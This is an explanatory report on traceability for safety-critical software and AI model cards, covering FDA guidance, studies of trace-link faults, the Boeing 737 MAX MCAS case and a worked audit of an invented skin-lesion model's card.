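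The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's plans for the previous fiscal year had put it on the "B-list" of documents to finish if resources allowed. On 1 October, FDA made it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. Its August discussion paper on the subject drew more than 500 comments, as RAPS's *GenAI* reports.

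The draft will remain a set of recommendations even when it is final. For tracing, it relies mainly on rules that apply to all device software. It recommends that manufacturers submit a risk management file and refer to ISO 14971, which calls for links from each identified hazard to its controls and their verification. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* notes that FDA's general software guidance, completed in 2023, also covers requirements, design specifications and unresolved faults. That guidance replaced an earlier one that had asked for a separate traceability analysis for all but the lowest-risk software.

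The card and the risk management file go into different parts of the submission, and the draft connects them only loosely. A manufacturer that relies on a warning in the labelling to control a risk should explain this in the risk assessment, and the labelling may include the card. The outline has a place for evidence such as a clinical trial number, but it does not call for references linking the card's statements about risk to individual entries in the file.

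The completed example is for an invented program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". Its risk section describes two main dangers, incorrect follow-up after a wrong result and too much reliance on the program's output. It also lists four controls (clinical validation, software testing, human factors testing and labelling) but doesn't match them to the dangers, so a reader could not reconstruct a single chain like the one for the pump.

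Comparing the example card with the material around it reveals several gaps that tracing could expose:

- **A claim broader than its evidence.** The card describes the program as suitable for patients above the age of 22, but the validation study excluded anyone with a pacemaker. The card mentions this only as a detail of the study.
- **An unreported limitation.** The card warns that only 10% of participants were under 40. The accompanying summary shows that 0.3% were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, which is about 75 of the 25,000 patients in the validation study. The card has no warning about such small groups.
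- **A missing topic.** FDA's outline includes the reproducibility of the program's outputs, which the completed card does not cover. FDA does allow that some elements may not be available for every device.
- **An ambiguous identifier.** The training data came from "Hospital A" and "Hospital B", and the validation sites have the letters A to E. Readers cannot tell whether the two sets overlap, although FDA recommends using unique names for sites and generally testing on data from sites that played no part in development.

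These gaps show how easily a detailed, well-organised card can omit information that is in its own supporting records, though they come from a teaching example and are not evidence of how manufacturers behave. FDA recommends that labelling describe "all known limitations", including those too mild to need a formal warning. A reviewer can check that the labelling is complete only by comparing it with a list of the limitations the manufacturer knows about. The risk management file and the list of unresolved faults would provide much of that list.

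### What a hazard list adds to a requirements list

In the aircraft example, the fuel monitor's matrix would not have revealed a missing requirement to warn about leaks. A hazard list can expose such an omission because it gives reviewers something to compare the requirements with. If the pump's hazard list includes air bubbles entering the vein but no requirement mentions air, the row for that hazard will have no control, requirement or test.

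The insurer could do the same for Harbour by listing the ways a wrong answer might hurt a customer, such as wrongly telling them that their policy covers flooding. If no evaluation run had tested such questions and the card did not mention them, the insurer would have found a missing topic. The list would be more useful if someone other than the card's author wrote it.

FDA expects manufacturers to look for hazards in normal use, faults and user error, and its draft also refers them to guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. But ISO 14971 requires tracing only for identified hazards. Suppose two identical pumps stand beside a bed, and a nurse silences the wrong alarm because both pumps sound the same. If nobody at the manufacturer had thought of this, the risk file could look complete without it, and the manufacturer might first learn of the danger from a problem report, after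 it had harmed a patient.

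## What trace links catch and miss in safety-critical projects

The matrices for the fuel monitor and the infusion pump are small enough to check by eye. A real project can have thousands of links, and engineers make many of them by hand while the requirements and code keep changing. Researchers have found many faults in such links, and some evidence that good links help developers. There is much less evidence on how often tracing reveals an omission that everyone would otherwise have missed.

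### What manufacturers sent to the FDA

Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined the tracing records in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the agency's reviewers to judge promptly whether the products were safe. Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2015) add, in the seminar report *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, that every submission showed some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance on tracing, but almost all had serious deficiencies.

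Some submissions lacked whole types of connection, which researchers call missing paths. The pump's records would have a missing path if the manufacturer had never linked any hazard to a test. Others lacked individual links, just as the fuel monitor's R5 had no test. Some links were redundant, and redundant links can contradict each other if someone updates only one. Finally, some links were at the wrong level of detail. If an engineer linked one requirement to a 300-page test report, the matrix cell would be full, but a reviewer would still have to search the report for the right test. These faults made it very difficult to understand why particular links were there.

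Ten submissions are too few to show how common each problem is across the industry. But the manufacturers knew a regulator would read these records, so records that nobody outside the company sees are unlikely to be better.

### Checking projects against a guideline

In 2014 Patrick Rempel and three colleagues, including Mäder and Cleland-Huang, tried a more systematic comparison. They turned each guideline into a model that a computer could check. The model lists the types of item the guideline mentions, such as requirements, source code and tests, and the links it prescribes between them. For the fuel monitor, part of the model would be an arrow between a box for requirements and a box for test cases.

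The next step is to match the project's records to the model. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, describes this as a separate stage because projects don't all use the same names or keep the same types of document. One team's "user story" may be a guideline's "software requirement." Once a person has settled such questions, the program can check each arrow. It reports a missing path if the project has no links at all for that arrow, and if only some items lack a link, it lists them.

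The researchers applied the method to seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries, using a guideline from each industry. None of the projects fully conformed. This is limited evidence about certified products, because many of the projects were open source and their developers may never have had to satisfy a regulator. Full conformity is also a strict test, since a single missing link makes a project fail.

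Such a program can check whether a required link exists, but not whether the two linked items belong together, so a project could pass with incorrect links.

### Links that are present but wrong

In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened in one car project. The records concerned fault codes, which a car stores when, for example, one of its control units stops receiving an expected message. The project had 1,320 stakeholder requirements, each typically about a single message or signal, and 48 system requirements, which were more detailed and could each cover many of them. Engineers had recorded 2,132 links between the two sets.

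Two of the researchers practised on 100 links, discussed difficult cases with the company's engineers, and then independently reviewed all 2,132. They agreed on nearly all and settled the rest by rechecking the requirements. They judged 219 links (10.3%) invalid, usually because the system requirement did not cover the message or signal that the stakeholder requirement was about.

The team then looked for missing links. Simple rules narrowed about 61,000 unlinked pairs of requirements to 1,919 plausible ones, and an LLM picked out 502 of these. The researchers checked all 502 by hand and confirmed 429. Together, the two reviews give an unusually full picture of one set of trace links:

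| | Link recorded | No link recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements belong together | 1,913 | At least 429 |
| They do not belong together | 219 | Not a fault |

About one recorded link in ten was wrong, and at least 18% of the links that should have existed were missing. These figures come from a single project and two kinds of fault code, so they may not apply elsewhere. The company's engineers already knew they had a problem and spent several weeks each year checking links by hand. They blamed some errors on simple mistakes and others on changes, such as when someone deleted a requirement or merged it with another but left the old link in place.

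A wrong link can do more harm than a missing one because it fills a cell that ought to be empty, so an engineer searching the matrix for gaps will pass over it. The engineer can find it only by reading both requirements, which is the slow work a matrix is supposed to reduce.

LLMs can do some of this reading, but a high accuracy score can hide a failure to catch invalid links. In the same study, Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, classified 90.6% of the links correctly but caught only 2.5% of the invalid ones, because it approved almost everything. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet six similar links as examples, three valid and three invalid, all already checked by people, it classified 98.9% of the links correctly and caught 93% of the invalid ones. It caught 75% when the examples came only from requirements with a different style of wording. Niu and colleagues expect newer models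 to do better.

Linked items can also disagree, like the fuel monitor's 90-litre and 60-litre thresholds. Niu and colleagues give the real example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a $327 million spacecraft lost because one program produced figures in imperial units when the mission's rules required metric. They blame a lack of end-to-end tracing, though a link alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

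### Whether tracing improves the software

Trace links take time and are often faulty, but they helped participants in the best-known experiment on their usefulness, Mäder and Egyed's *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015). The 71 participants repeated real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on whether they understood the problem, not on how well they could program. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

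That is a large effect, but the experiment measured maintenance. Participants had a known change to make, and the links helped them find the relevant code. They were not asked to look for a missing requirement or a test that was never run. The result suggests that links would help a programmer repair the pump's drug limits, but it is little evidence of whether they would help an auditor notice that the pump had no protection against air bubbles.

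*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) describes a follow-up that used records from several real open-source projects. For each software component, the researchers measured how well the existing links supported a given development activity and compared this with the number of defects. *Preventing Defects* (Rempel and Mäder, 2017), the fullest version of this work, covered 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects. It measured how complete the links were for four activities. For three of them, more complete links were associated with a lower defect rate.

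The authors conclude that more complete links reduce defects. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that careful teams both keep better links and write better code. Defect counts can also miss omissions. If nobody wrote a requirement for a leak warning and no pilot complained, the fuel monitor's defect count would not include the missing warning. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a collection of short papers on the field's open problems, Mäder calls for more research on other uses of tracing, such as working out what a change will affect.

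Evidence from inside companies is scarce. Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022), in *When Traceability Goes Awry*, cite a review of 63 papers on tracing in which only 16% of the studies evaluated it in an industrial setting. They knew of no empirical evidence from industry for the common claim that software projects need tracing to succeed.

In the researchers' own project, a large telecommunications company wanted to know why its products seemed worse in use than its testing effort would suggest. The researchers planned to compare requirements that had caused trouble with those that had not, and to examine the tests for each. Everyone assumed that links between requirements and tests existed, but they were generally missing, and in most cases the researchers could not reconstruct them.

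The company's requirement specifications averaged 20 to 40 pages, and its requirements tool had a field for related fault reports. But the specifications, fault reports, manual tests and automated tests were in separate systems. The company made products such as billing and mobile payment systems, so no aviation or medical regulator was asking for a traceability matrix. Even where links to tests do exist, they can be misleading. Managers in the study suspected that testers were deliberately writing "happy" test cases, which check that the software works when everything goes well. A requirement with only a happy test would look fully covered in a matrix.

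### Complete relative to what

The usual measure of a matrix's completeness is a simple fraction:

completeness = items that have the required link ÷ items entered in the matrix

Suppose the pump's manufacturer has entered 40 hazards and linked each to a control and a test. The matrix is 100% complete. Then an engineer realises that a nurse might silence the wrong pump's alarm, and enters this as hazard 41. It has no control yet, so completeness falls to 40 out of 41, or 97.6%, even though the manufacturer now knows more about its product.

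A perfect score therefore shows only that the team has dealt with everything on its list. A team judged by the score also has a reason not to look for new hazards. The score does not measure whether the assumptions behind a full row are sound.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what this limit can mean in practice. Boeing developed the aircraft under certification rules far stricter than any that apply to model cards. Lion Air Flight 610 still crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

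Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control software. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights a sensor wrongly reported a very steep angle, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

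The MCAS software did what its designers had specified, and the official investigations blamed its design and the assumptions behind it, not a programming error. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had designed MCAS to use only one at a time. MCAS would also act again if the sensor still showed a steep angle after the pilots had corrected its first movement of the stabiliser. At low speeds, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time, compared with 0.6 degrees in an earlier version that worked only at high speed.

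Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots recognising an unwanted MCAS activation and countering it with the ordinary controls, according to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but its engineers produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The pilots in the simulator had none of these distractions. For normal flight, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

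Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the Lion Air crash, reached a similar conclusion in its final report the following month. It found that relying on a single sensor had met the certification requirements, but that this assessment rested on incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond and an incomplete review of the warnings they would face.

In a matrix like the pump's, the row for this hazard might have looked as follows:

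| Hazardous situation | Control | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS pushes the nose down when it should not | The pilots recognise the problem and correct it | Simulator session: the pilots regained control |

Every cell in the row is filled, and each link is valid. To find the weakness, a reviewer would have had to ask whether the simulated fault resembled one in flight. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider how all the alerts a failure could cause would affect pilots' responses. That would change what the safety assessment has to contain, whereas adding links between the existing items would not have.

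Other gaps in the same programme were the kind that tracing can expose. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the outcome catastrophic. Boeing recorded this internally but did not tell the FAA. In model card terms, this was an unreported result. An auditor who traced backward from the simulator records to the safety assessment could have found it, if the records included that session.

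The change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees should also have led engineers to review everything that depended on the old figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in October 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed. A tracing tool would normally mark the links between the changed design and those assessments as suspect. Someone would still have had to act on the warning and realise that a larger movement at low speed needed new simulator tests.

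The clearest case for ordinary tracing is the MAX alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most of the aircraft, because the software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, months after the first deliveries, and planned to correct it in a later update. The requirement existed but the software did not meet it, so a test of that requirement on an aircraft without the optional display would have failed. But if the only linked test had used an aircraft with the display, the matrix would have shown the requirement with a passed test.

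### Links made for the auditor

Some weaknesses in these records come from people's reasons for making them. At the 2015 seminar, Jane Cleland-Huang, a leading researcher in the field, criticised the tracing rules themselves. She said many teams add links as an afterthought, mainly to comply with the rules, and that they regard the work as a burden and seldom use the links for anything else. Rempel likewise found that projects rarely plan their tracing, and warned that people then rely on doubtful links for important decisions.

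Cleland-Huang places much of the blame for missing links on the guidelines, which tend to call for links between almost every pair of item types and give only weak reasons for each. Developers who do not see the point deliver only some of the links. Certifiers often accept this, so the next team has little reason to do more.

Omissions are especially hard to find when engineers add trace links late. An engineer who links a requirement to its code on the day they write the code knows why the two belong together. If they fill in the matrix a month before an audit instead, the program is already finished and they have a strong incentive to find a match for every requirement, so the fuel monitor's flight-time function might end up linked to R1.

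Cleland-Huang suggests it might be better to focus on links between hazards, safety claims, and the evidence for those claims. For MCAS, this would turn the assumption about pilots into a claim with its own row, perhaps "pilots can correct an unwanted activation even when the sensor failure sets off other alarms". The simulator session would not have supported that claim, because it included no other alarms. If the engineers had written only "pilots can correct an unwanted activation", the session would have seemed enough. The method makes assumptions easier to challenge, but people still have to write them down precisely.

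The proposal was untested, and changing what people link may not be enough. Medical-device makers already have to trace hazards to controls and tests, yet the FDA submissions still had serious gaps.

The existing practice also has benefits that a chain from hazards to evidence would lack. NASA argues that two-way tracing helps a team build everything the requirements call for and nothing else, and makes people less likely to misread a requirement when they break it into smaller ones. A hazard list would probably not mention the flight-time function, because anyone who knew of a danger in it would have written a requirement for it.

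Links can also be useful long after the audit. At the same seminar, Markus Borg presented a tool that uses the links from past repairs at an automation company to suggest what a new repair might affect. In a test on 12 years of fault reports, the tool's first ten suggestions included about 40% of the items that the repairs had affected. That is too few to replace an engineer's own analysis, but it gives the engineer a place to start.

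Both sides of this argument want people to make links earlier and with less effort. Cleland-Huang favours recording them as a by-product of normal work, such as by having programmers tag each piece of code with the request that prompted it. Rempel built a prototype that repeats its checks whenever an item changes. One aim was to ease what Open-DO, a European initiative on safety-critical software, calls the "Big Freeze", in which the cost of recertifying a product discourages its maker from changing it. These methods would prevent many late, missing and outdated links, but they would not have led Boeing to simulate a failed sensor, because a tool that records work as people do it cannot record a test they leave out.

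## How to build a traceability matrix for a model card

The people who document an AI model usually start with a finished model, a log of test results and a few pages of prose. Before they can trace anything, they have to turn the prose into a list of claims and decide what to compare the claims with. An aircraft team can build its matrix as it develops the software, because it writes its requirements before most of the code.

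The procedure has five steps: split the prose into single claims, reword each claim so that a result could contradict it, list the relevant evidence and topics from sources outside the card, link the claims to them, and search for items that have no link. The example is Juniper, an invented model that examines photographs of skin lesions. Its card ends with a table of results from seven evaluation runs. The text above the table is short:

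> Juniper helps family doctors decide which skin lesions to refer to a dermatologist. We trained it on photographs from Northgate and Elmfield hospitals. On photographs from Westport hospital, it detected more than 90% of melanomas and correctly cleared more than 80% of harmless lesions. It is equally accurate on all skin tones. It also works with phone photographs and prompts the user for a new picture if the image is blurred. It is less reliable on lesions under the nails or beneath thick hair, and we have not tested it on children.

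### Splitting the prose into claims

Splitting text into checkable statements is a common task in fact-checking research, and some of the rules also apply to model cards. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look up documents before answering, includes instructions for an LLM that breaks answers into claims. The LLM should make each claim checkable by itself, keep dates, quantities and negations, and add nothing. It should also split a sentence at "and" if the two halves could get different verdicts. Juniper's sentence about the Westport photographs needs such a split, because a model that referred every patient would detect all the melanomas but clear none of the harmless lesions.

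Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so "it" becomes "Juniper". LLMs usually do this well, but they sometimes add information that isn't in the source. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports a manual review of 80 sentences, of which the LLM handled 76 correctly. Three of the four failures were additions of this kind, such as what powers a conventional car. In a model card, such an addition would create a claim the developer never made.

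Duplicate claims need to be merged. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examined ten model cards and ten datasheets, which are similar documents for datasets. One of the datasheets stated in three different ways that radiologists had labelled the images. Counting this as three claims with evidence would make the document look better supported than it is.

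People also disagree about what counts as relevant. When two researchers checked a sample of a third's work, they disputed 19 of 325 extracted requirements in one case and 35 of 317 in the other. The team then wrote down its criteria. For example, a limit on how people can use the model was relevant, but a general fact about machine learning was not. In the next sample, disputes fell to 10 and 17 out of 331.

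Juniper's card splits into six claims. The opening sentence, about family doctors, describes a purpose, so it belongs with the required topics, and the final sentence belongs with the known limitations. An auditor should keep the original sentence beside each claim so others can check the split.

### Making each claim testable

As it stands, "works with phone photographs" is nearly impossible to contradict, because even a poor classifier works some of the time. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives a definition that solves this problem. A requirement for an AI system consists of an evaluation dataset *D*, one or more metrics *m*, and a threshold *τ* for each metric. If lower values are better, a version *c* of the system meets the requirement when:

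m(c, D) ≤ τ

For metrics such as accuracy, where higher is better, the sign is reversed. Juniper's claims might then look like this:

| Wording in the card | Testable claim |
|---|---|
| Trained on photographs from Northgate and Elmfield | Every training photograph came from one of these two hospitals |
| Detected more than 90% of melanomas | Juniper detects more than 90% of the melanomas in the Westport photographs |
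| Cleared more than 80% of harmless lesions | Juniper clears more than 80% of the harmless lesions in the Westport photographs |
| Equally accurate on all skin tones | The share of melanomas that Juniper detects differs by at most 5 percentage points between lighter and darker skin |
| Works with phone photographs | Juniper detects at least 85% of melanomas in phone photographs |
| Asks for a new picture if the image is blurred | Juniper asks for a new picture for at least 90% of blurred images |

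The card contains no thresholds for the last three claims, so the auditor had to supply them, and that choice can decide whether a claim passes. If the gap between skin tones is 16 points, the claim fails with a threshold of 5 and passes with a threshold of 20. The auditor should set the thresholds before seeing the results, preferably with the developer's agreement.

Claims about data need the same treatment. Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, turn qualities such as completeness and balance into goals, some with numerical targets. For example, they rate the balance between categories in a classifier's training data from 0 to 100%, with a threshold of 50%. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) builds on a template in which every data requirement must have fields for evidence and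 acceptance criteria, so filling in such a template shows which claims have neither.

Existing formats for requirements can hold much of what model cards contain. Peng and colleagues judged that 83% of the sentences in an average model card were relevant to requirements, and 88% in an average datasheet. They had deliberately looked for good examples, so ordinary cards may contain less relevant material. They then tried to rewrite the relevant sentences in three established formats. EARS and Rupp's template are sets of sentence patterns, such as "When the user does X, the system shall do Y". Volere is a longer form with fields for dependencies, risks and open issues.

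EARS captured 37% to 79% of the relevant sentences, depending on the document, and Rupp's template captured 41% to 80%. Volere captured all of them, but only because its other fields could hold background facts. Limitations were particularly hard to fit into the sentence patterns. Meta had tested LLaMA 2 only in English, and rewriting that as "the model shall be tested in multiple languages" would turn a limitation into a commitment. EARS also allows only the word "shall", so a statement that a dataset is "believed to be more representative" loses its uncertainty. Keeping limitations on a separate list is therefore safer than rewriting them as requirements.

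Software can catch some bad wording. Arief, Khatim and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, built a checker with eight rules and tested it by planting faults in 36 requirements. It caught every removal of acceptance criteria. When they added the words "fast and user-friendly", it raised a new warning in only 17 cases, all because of the "and". It always missed a second requirement added to the first. Such a checker is a useful first filter, but a person or an LLM still has to consider what each claim means.

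### Listing what exists outside the card

The auditor now needs four lists, drawn from sources other than the card: evaluation runs, datasets, known limitations and required topics. An auditor who copied the runs from Juniper's results table would list seven reported runs and miss any that the table omitted.

| List | Where to look | Juniper's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | Experiment-tracking software, test scripts and outside testers' reports | Nine runs |
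| Datasets | Training scripts, storage records and licences | Northgate and Elmfield photographs for training; Westport photographs and phone photographs from an online clinic for testing |
| Known limitations | Fault reports, customer complaints and internal reviews | Nails, thick hair, children, indoor lighting and tattoos |
| Required topics | Laws, regulators' guidance and published outlines | Intended use, unsuitable uses, training data, test data, overall accuracy, accuracy by skin type, limitations and how to interpret the output |

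An outsider may not have access to the first three lists. Public collections of test results, such as the one Reuel and colleagues used, can replace part of the run log, but they contain only what somebody chose to publish.

Puhlfürß and colleagues found that ethics guidelines are a fuller source of required topics than documentation frameworks. For a medical model, FDA's outline is an obvious source. Juniper's list includes accuracy by skin type because Mitchell and colleagues suggested reporting results by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from very light to very dark skin.

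### Linking claims to evidence

A link should record how the evidence bears on the claim. Three labels are enough for most cases:

- **Supports:** the result meets the claim's threshold under the conditions the claim describes.
- **Contradicts:** the result is incompatible with the claim.
- **Limits:** the claim holds in general or in some conditions, but the evidence shows that it fails in others.

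The instructions in *EvoTrustRAG* use similar labels for supported and contradicted claims, and mark the rest "not enough information". A claim counts as "supported" only if the evidence matches its subject, value and period, among other things. A model card needs the extra label for limits because many of its claims are true on average but false for some group of users or images.

The matrix must also specify exactly which result each link points to. Reuel and colleagues arrange test scores in five levels: a family of tests, a collection that combines several tests, the individual test, a part of that test, and the metric. With these levels, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" can be traced to its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of that test, as reported by one organisation. The matrix must likewise specify what Juniper's "accuracy" measures, since it could mean melanomas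 detected, harmless lesions cleared, or both.

For Juniper, the links to the nine runs look like this:

| Run | Test | Result | Link | In the card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Westport photographs from 2024 | Detected 93% of melanomas, cleared 84% of harmless lesions | Supports the melanoma and harmless-lesion claims | Yes |
| 2 | Westport photographs from 2025 | Detected 91%, cleared 82% | Supports the same two claims | Yes |
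| 3 | Phone photographs in daylight | Detected 88% of melanomas | Supports the phone claim | Yes |
| 4 | The same, with older phones | Detected 86% | Supports the phone claim | Yes |
| 5 | Phone photographs under indoor lighting | Detected 74% | Limits the phone claim | No |
| 6 | Heavily blurred images | Asked for a new picture for 98% | Supports the blur claim | Yes |
| 7 | Slightly blurred images | Asked for a new picture for 91% | Supports the blur claim | Yes |
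| 8 | Lesions under the nails | Detected 61% of melanomas | Limits the melanoma claim | Yes |
| 9 | Westport photographs grouped by skin type | Detected 94% on lighter skin and 78% on darker skin | Contradicts the skin-tone claim | No |

The evidence for the remaining claim, about the training photographs, is the training log rather than a run. The log lists files only from Northgate and Elmfield.

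The developer had not linked any run to the skin-tone claim. An auditor who traced forward from the card would find no evidence for it and might assume nobody had done the test. Tracing backward from run 9 shows somebody did, and that the claim is false. This problem is not visible in the overall scores. If one in ten of the Westport melanomas was on darker skin, rates of 94% and 78% would average just over 92%.

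The gap is invented but realistic. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combined earlier studies and found that AUROC, a common performance measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin examination with magnifying instruments, reports that studies rarely give accuracy separately by skin type. An unsupported claim of equal accuracy would therefore be easy to make and hard for a reader to check elsewhere.

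### Five ratios

The last step is to search the matrix for items without links. Five ratios summarise the result:

| Ratio | Calculation | Juniper | Gap it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence | Claims with at least one supporting link ÷ all claims | 5/6 | Unsupported claims |
| Runs reported | Runs whose results are in the card ÷ all runs in the log | 7/9 | Unreported results |
| Datasets disclosed | Datasets named in the card ÷ all datasets used | 3/4 | Unreported results (data sources) |
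| Known limitations disclosed | Limitations described in the card ÷ all those on record | 3/5 | Unreported results (limitations) |
| Required topics covered | Topics the card addresses ÷ all topics on the outside list | 6/8 | Missing topics |

Only the claim about skin tones lacks evidence. The card leaves out two runs (the indoor test and the skin-tone test), two limitations (indoor lighting and tattoos) and two topics (unsuitable uses and how to interpret the output). It gives results for phone photographs but doesn't mention that the photographs came from an online clinic's patients.

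Only supporting links count toward the first ratio. If contradicting links counted too, adding run 9 would raise the score to 6/6 even though that run shows a claim is false. The auditor should list contradicted claims separately and deal with them first.

The fifth ratio is the most lenient. Juniper's card gets credit for covering accuracy by skin type because it has a sentence on the subject, even though that sentence is false. Under a stricter rule that required a figure for each skin type, the score would be 5/8.

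The ratios treat every item as equally important. The missing tattoo warning and the missing skin-tone result each count as one item, though the second could delay the diagnosis of many more melanomas. The five ratios average 74%, a figure that is no use to a doctor. The ratios are best used to find which items are missing.

### Deleting a run and overlooking a failure

Suppose someone at the company now deletes run 9 from the log. The share of runs reported rises from 7/9 (78%) to 7/8 (88%), although the card and the model haven't changed. The record is worse because it no longer contains the evidence that the skin-tone claim is false, so the claim now looks merely untested to an auditor.

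The score rises because the deletion lowers the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. Deleting any unreported run has the same effect. If the company also deleted the indoor test, the score would be 7/7. It could reach 100% honestly by publishing both results, for a score of 9/9, but readers who saw only the percentage could not tell which it had done.

Now suppose the log is restored, but Juniper has another fault. It misses most melanomas under the white film that some sunscreens leave on the skin. Nobody has tested for this, complained about it or thought to put it on a list.

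| Ratio | Original record | After deleting run 9 | Original record, with the sunscreen fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Runs reported | 7/9 | 7/8 | 7/9 |
| Datasets disclosed | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Known limitations disclosed | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Required topics covered | 6/8 | 6/8 | 6/8 |

None of the five ratios changes, because nobody has recognised the sunscreen fault as a risk and it isn't on any list. In aircraft software, structural coverage partly guards against such gaps because it can reveal code that no test has run, but none of the ratios provides a similar check for Juniper. If someone later tested sunscreen and the company left the result off the card, the share of runs reported would fall to 7/10, much as the pump's completeness score fell when an engineer added a new hazard.

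### Keeping the chain in software

An auditor could do all this in a spreadsheet, but several projects have built software that stores the links and checks them automatically. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023) proposed one of the earlier systems, Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE). They argued that existing tools recorded experiments without connecting the results to the finished system's requirements, and that model cards documented the model but not the process of evaluating it.

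In MLTE, a team first negotiates what the model must do and writes a specification, a list of properties such as accuracy or training cost. For each property, a measurement produces a figure and a validator compares it with the acceptable range. The software stores the results and combines them with the specification in a report. For Juniper's melanoma claim, the measurement would be the share of melanomas detected, and the validator would check that it was above 90%. At the time, the prototype had not yet been evaluated empirically.

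VNVSPEC, a program by Arief and colleagues, takes a similar approach and connects to the testing tools that programmers already use. In their example, a medical-image service should not return a diagnosis if the image quality is too poor. They narrow this to a requirement that the service must abstain whenever a neural network gives the image a blur score above 0.35. A programmer then writes a test with blurred images and tags it with the requirement's identifier. Each time the test runs, VNVSPEC stores a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

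Passing the narrower requirement does not count as passing the broader one. Blur is only one form of poor quality, so the broader requirement remains inconclusive until it has its own test. The same rule is sensible for model cards, where a claim such as "safe for clinical use" may rest on a few narrow tests.

By default, the program gives an overall verdict of fail if any piece of evidence fails, and it marks a requirement inconclusive if the requirement calls for a test but has none. Under these rules, the skin-tone claim would fail with run 9 in the log and become inconclusive once the run was deleted, which is better for the company than a fail but still not a pass. VNVSPEC can also compare two reports and list the requirements whose evidence has disappeared, so anyone with the earlier report could detect the deletion.

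VNVSPEC does not flag suspect links, and its evidence never expires. Its ready-made connections to two popular machine-learning libraries record a pass by default without checking the acceptance criteria, so a careless team could fill its matrix with meaningless passes. The program's developers did all the evaluation themselves, partly by applying it to its own 36 requirements, and could not report any use by an independent team.

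*A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) describes a useful format for recording claims, developed for brain imaging. Each scientific claim gets a "claim card", a small file that holds the sentence, a unique identifier, the dataset, the number of samples, the statistical result and the claim's current status. If Juniper's developer had kept such a file for each claim, the skin-tone file would have had an empty result field before anyone published the model card.

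### What a supporting link leaves open

A supporting link shows that evidence exists, but judging whether it is good enough is a separate step. A matrix can make weak evidence look as solid as strong evidence.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) worked backward from the claims in OpenAI's system card to the requirements they seemed intended to meet. One was "GPT-5 shall be fair". The card did not define fairness, and the only evidence for this requirement was the result of one benchmark, BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. The researchers also cite work showing that BBQ needed new questions to capture social biases specific to Korea. The requirement would count as supported because it is linked to a test result, but the test covers only part of what most people mean by fairness.

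The number of cases also matters. *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling* found no significant difference between an AI system's performance on dark skin and its performance on the rest of the test set for any of eight skin features. But the dark-skin group had only 28 to 47 images, depending on the feature, and according to the study, failing to detect a difference does not confirm that there is none.

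A calculation for Juniper shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Suppose the company retrains the model and tests it on 30 melanomas on darker skin. The model detects 27 of them, or 90%, compared with 94% on lighter skin. The 4-point gap meets the 5-point threshold, so the new run supports the claim. However, the 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 30 is about 74% to 97%, so the true gap could be 20 points, or there could be none.

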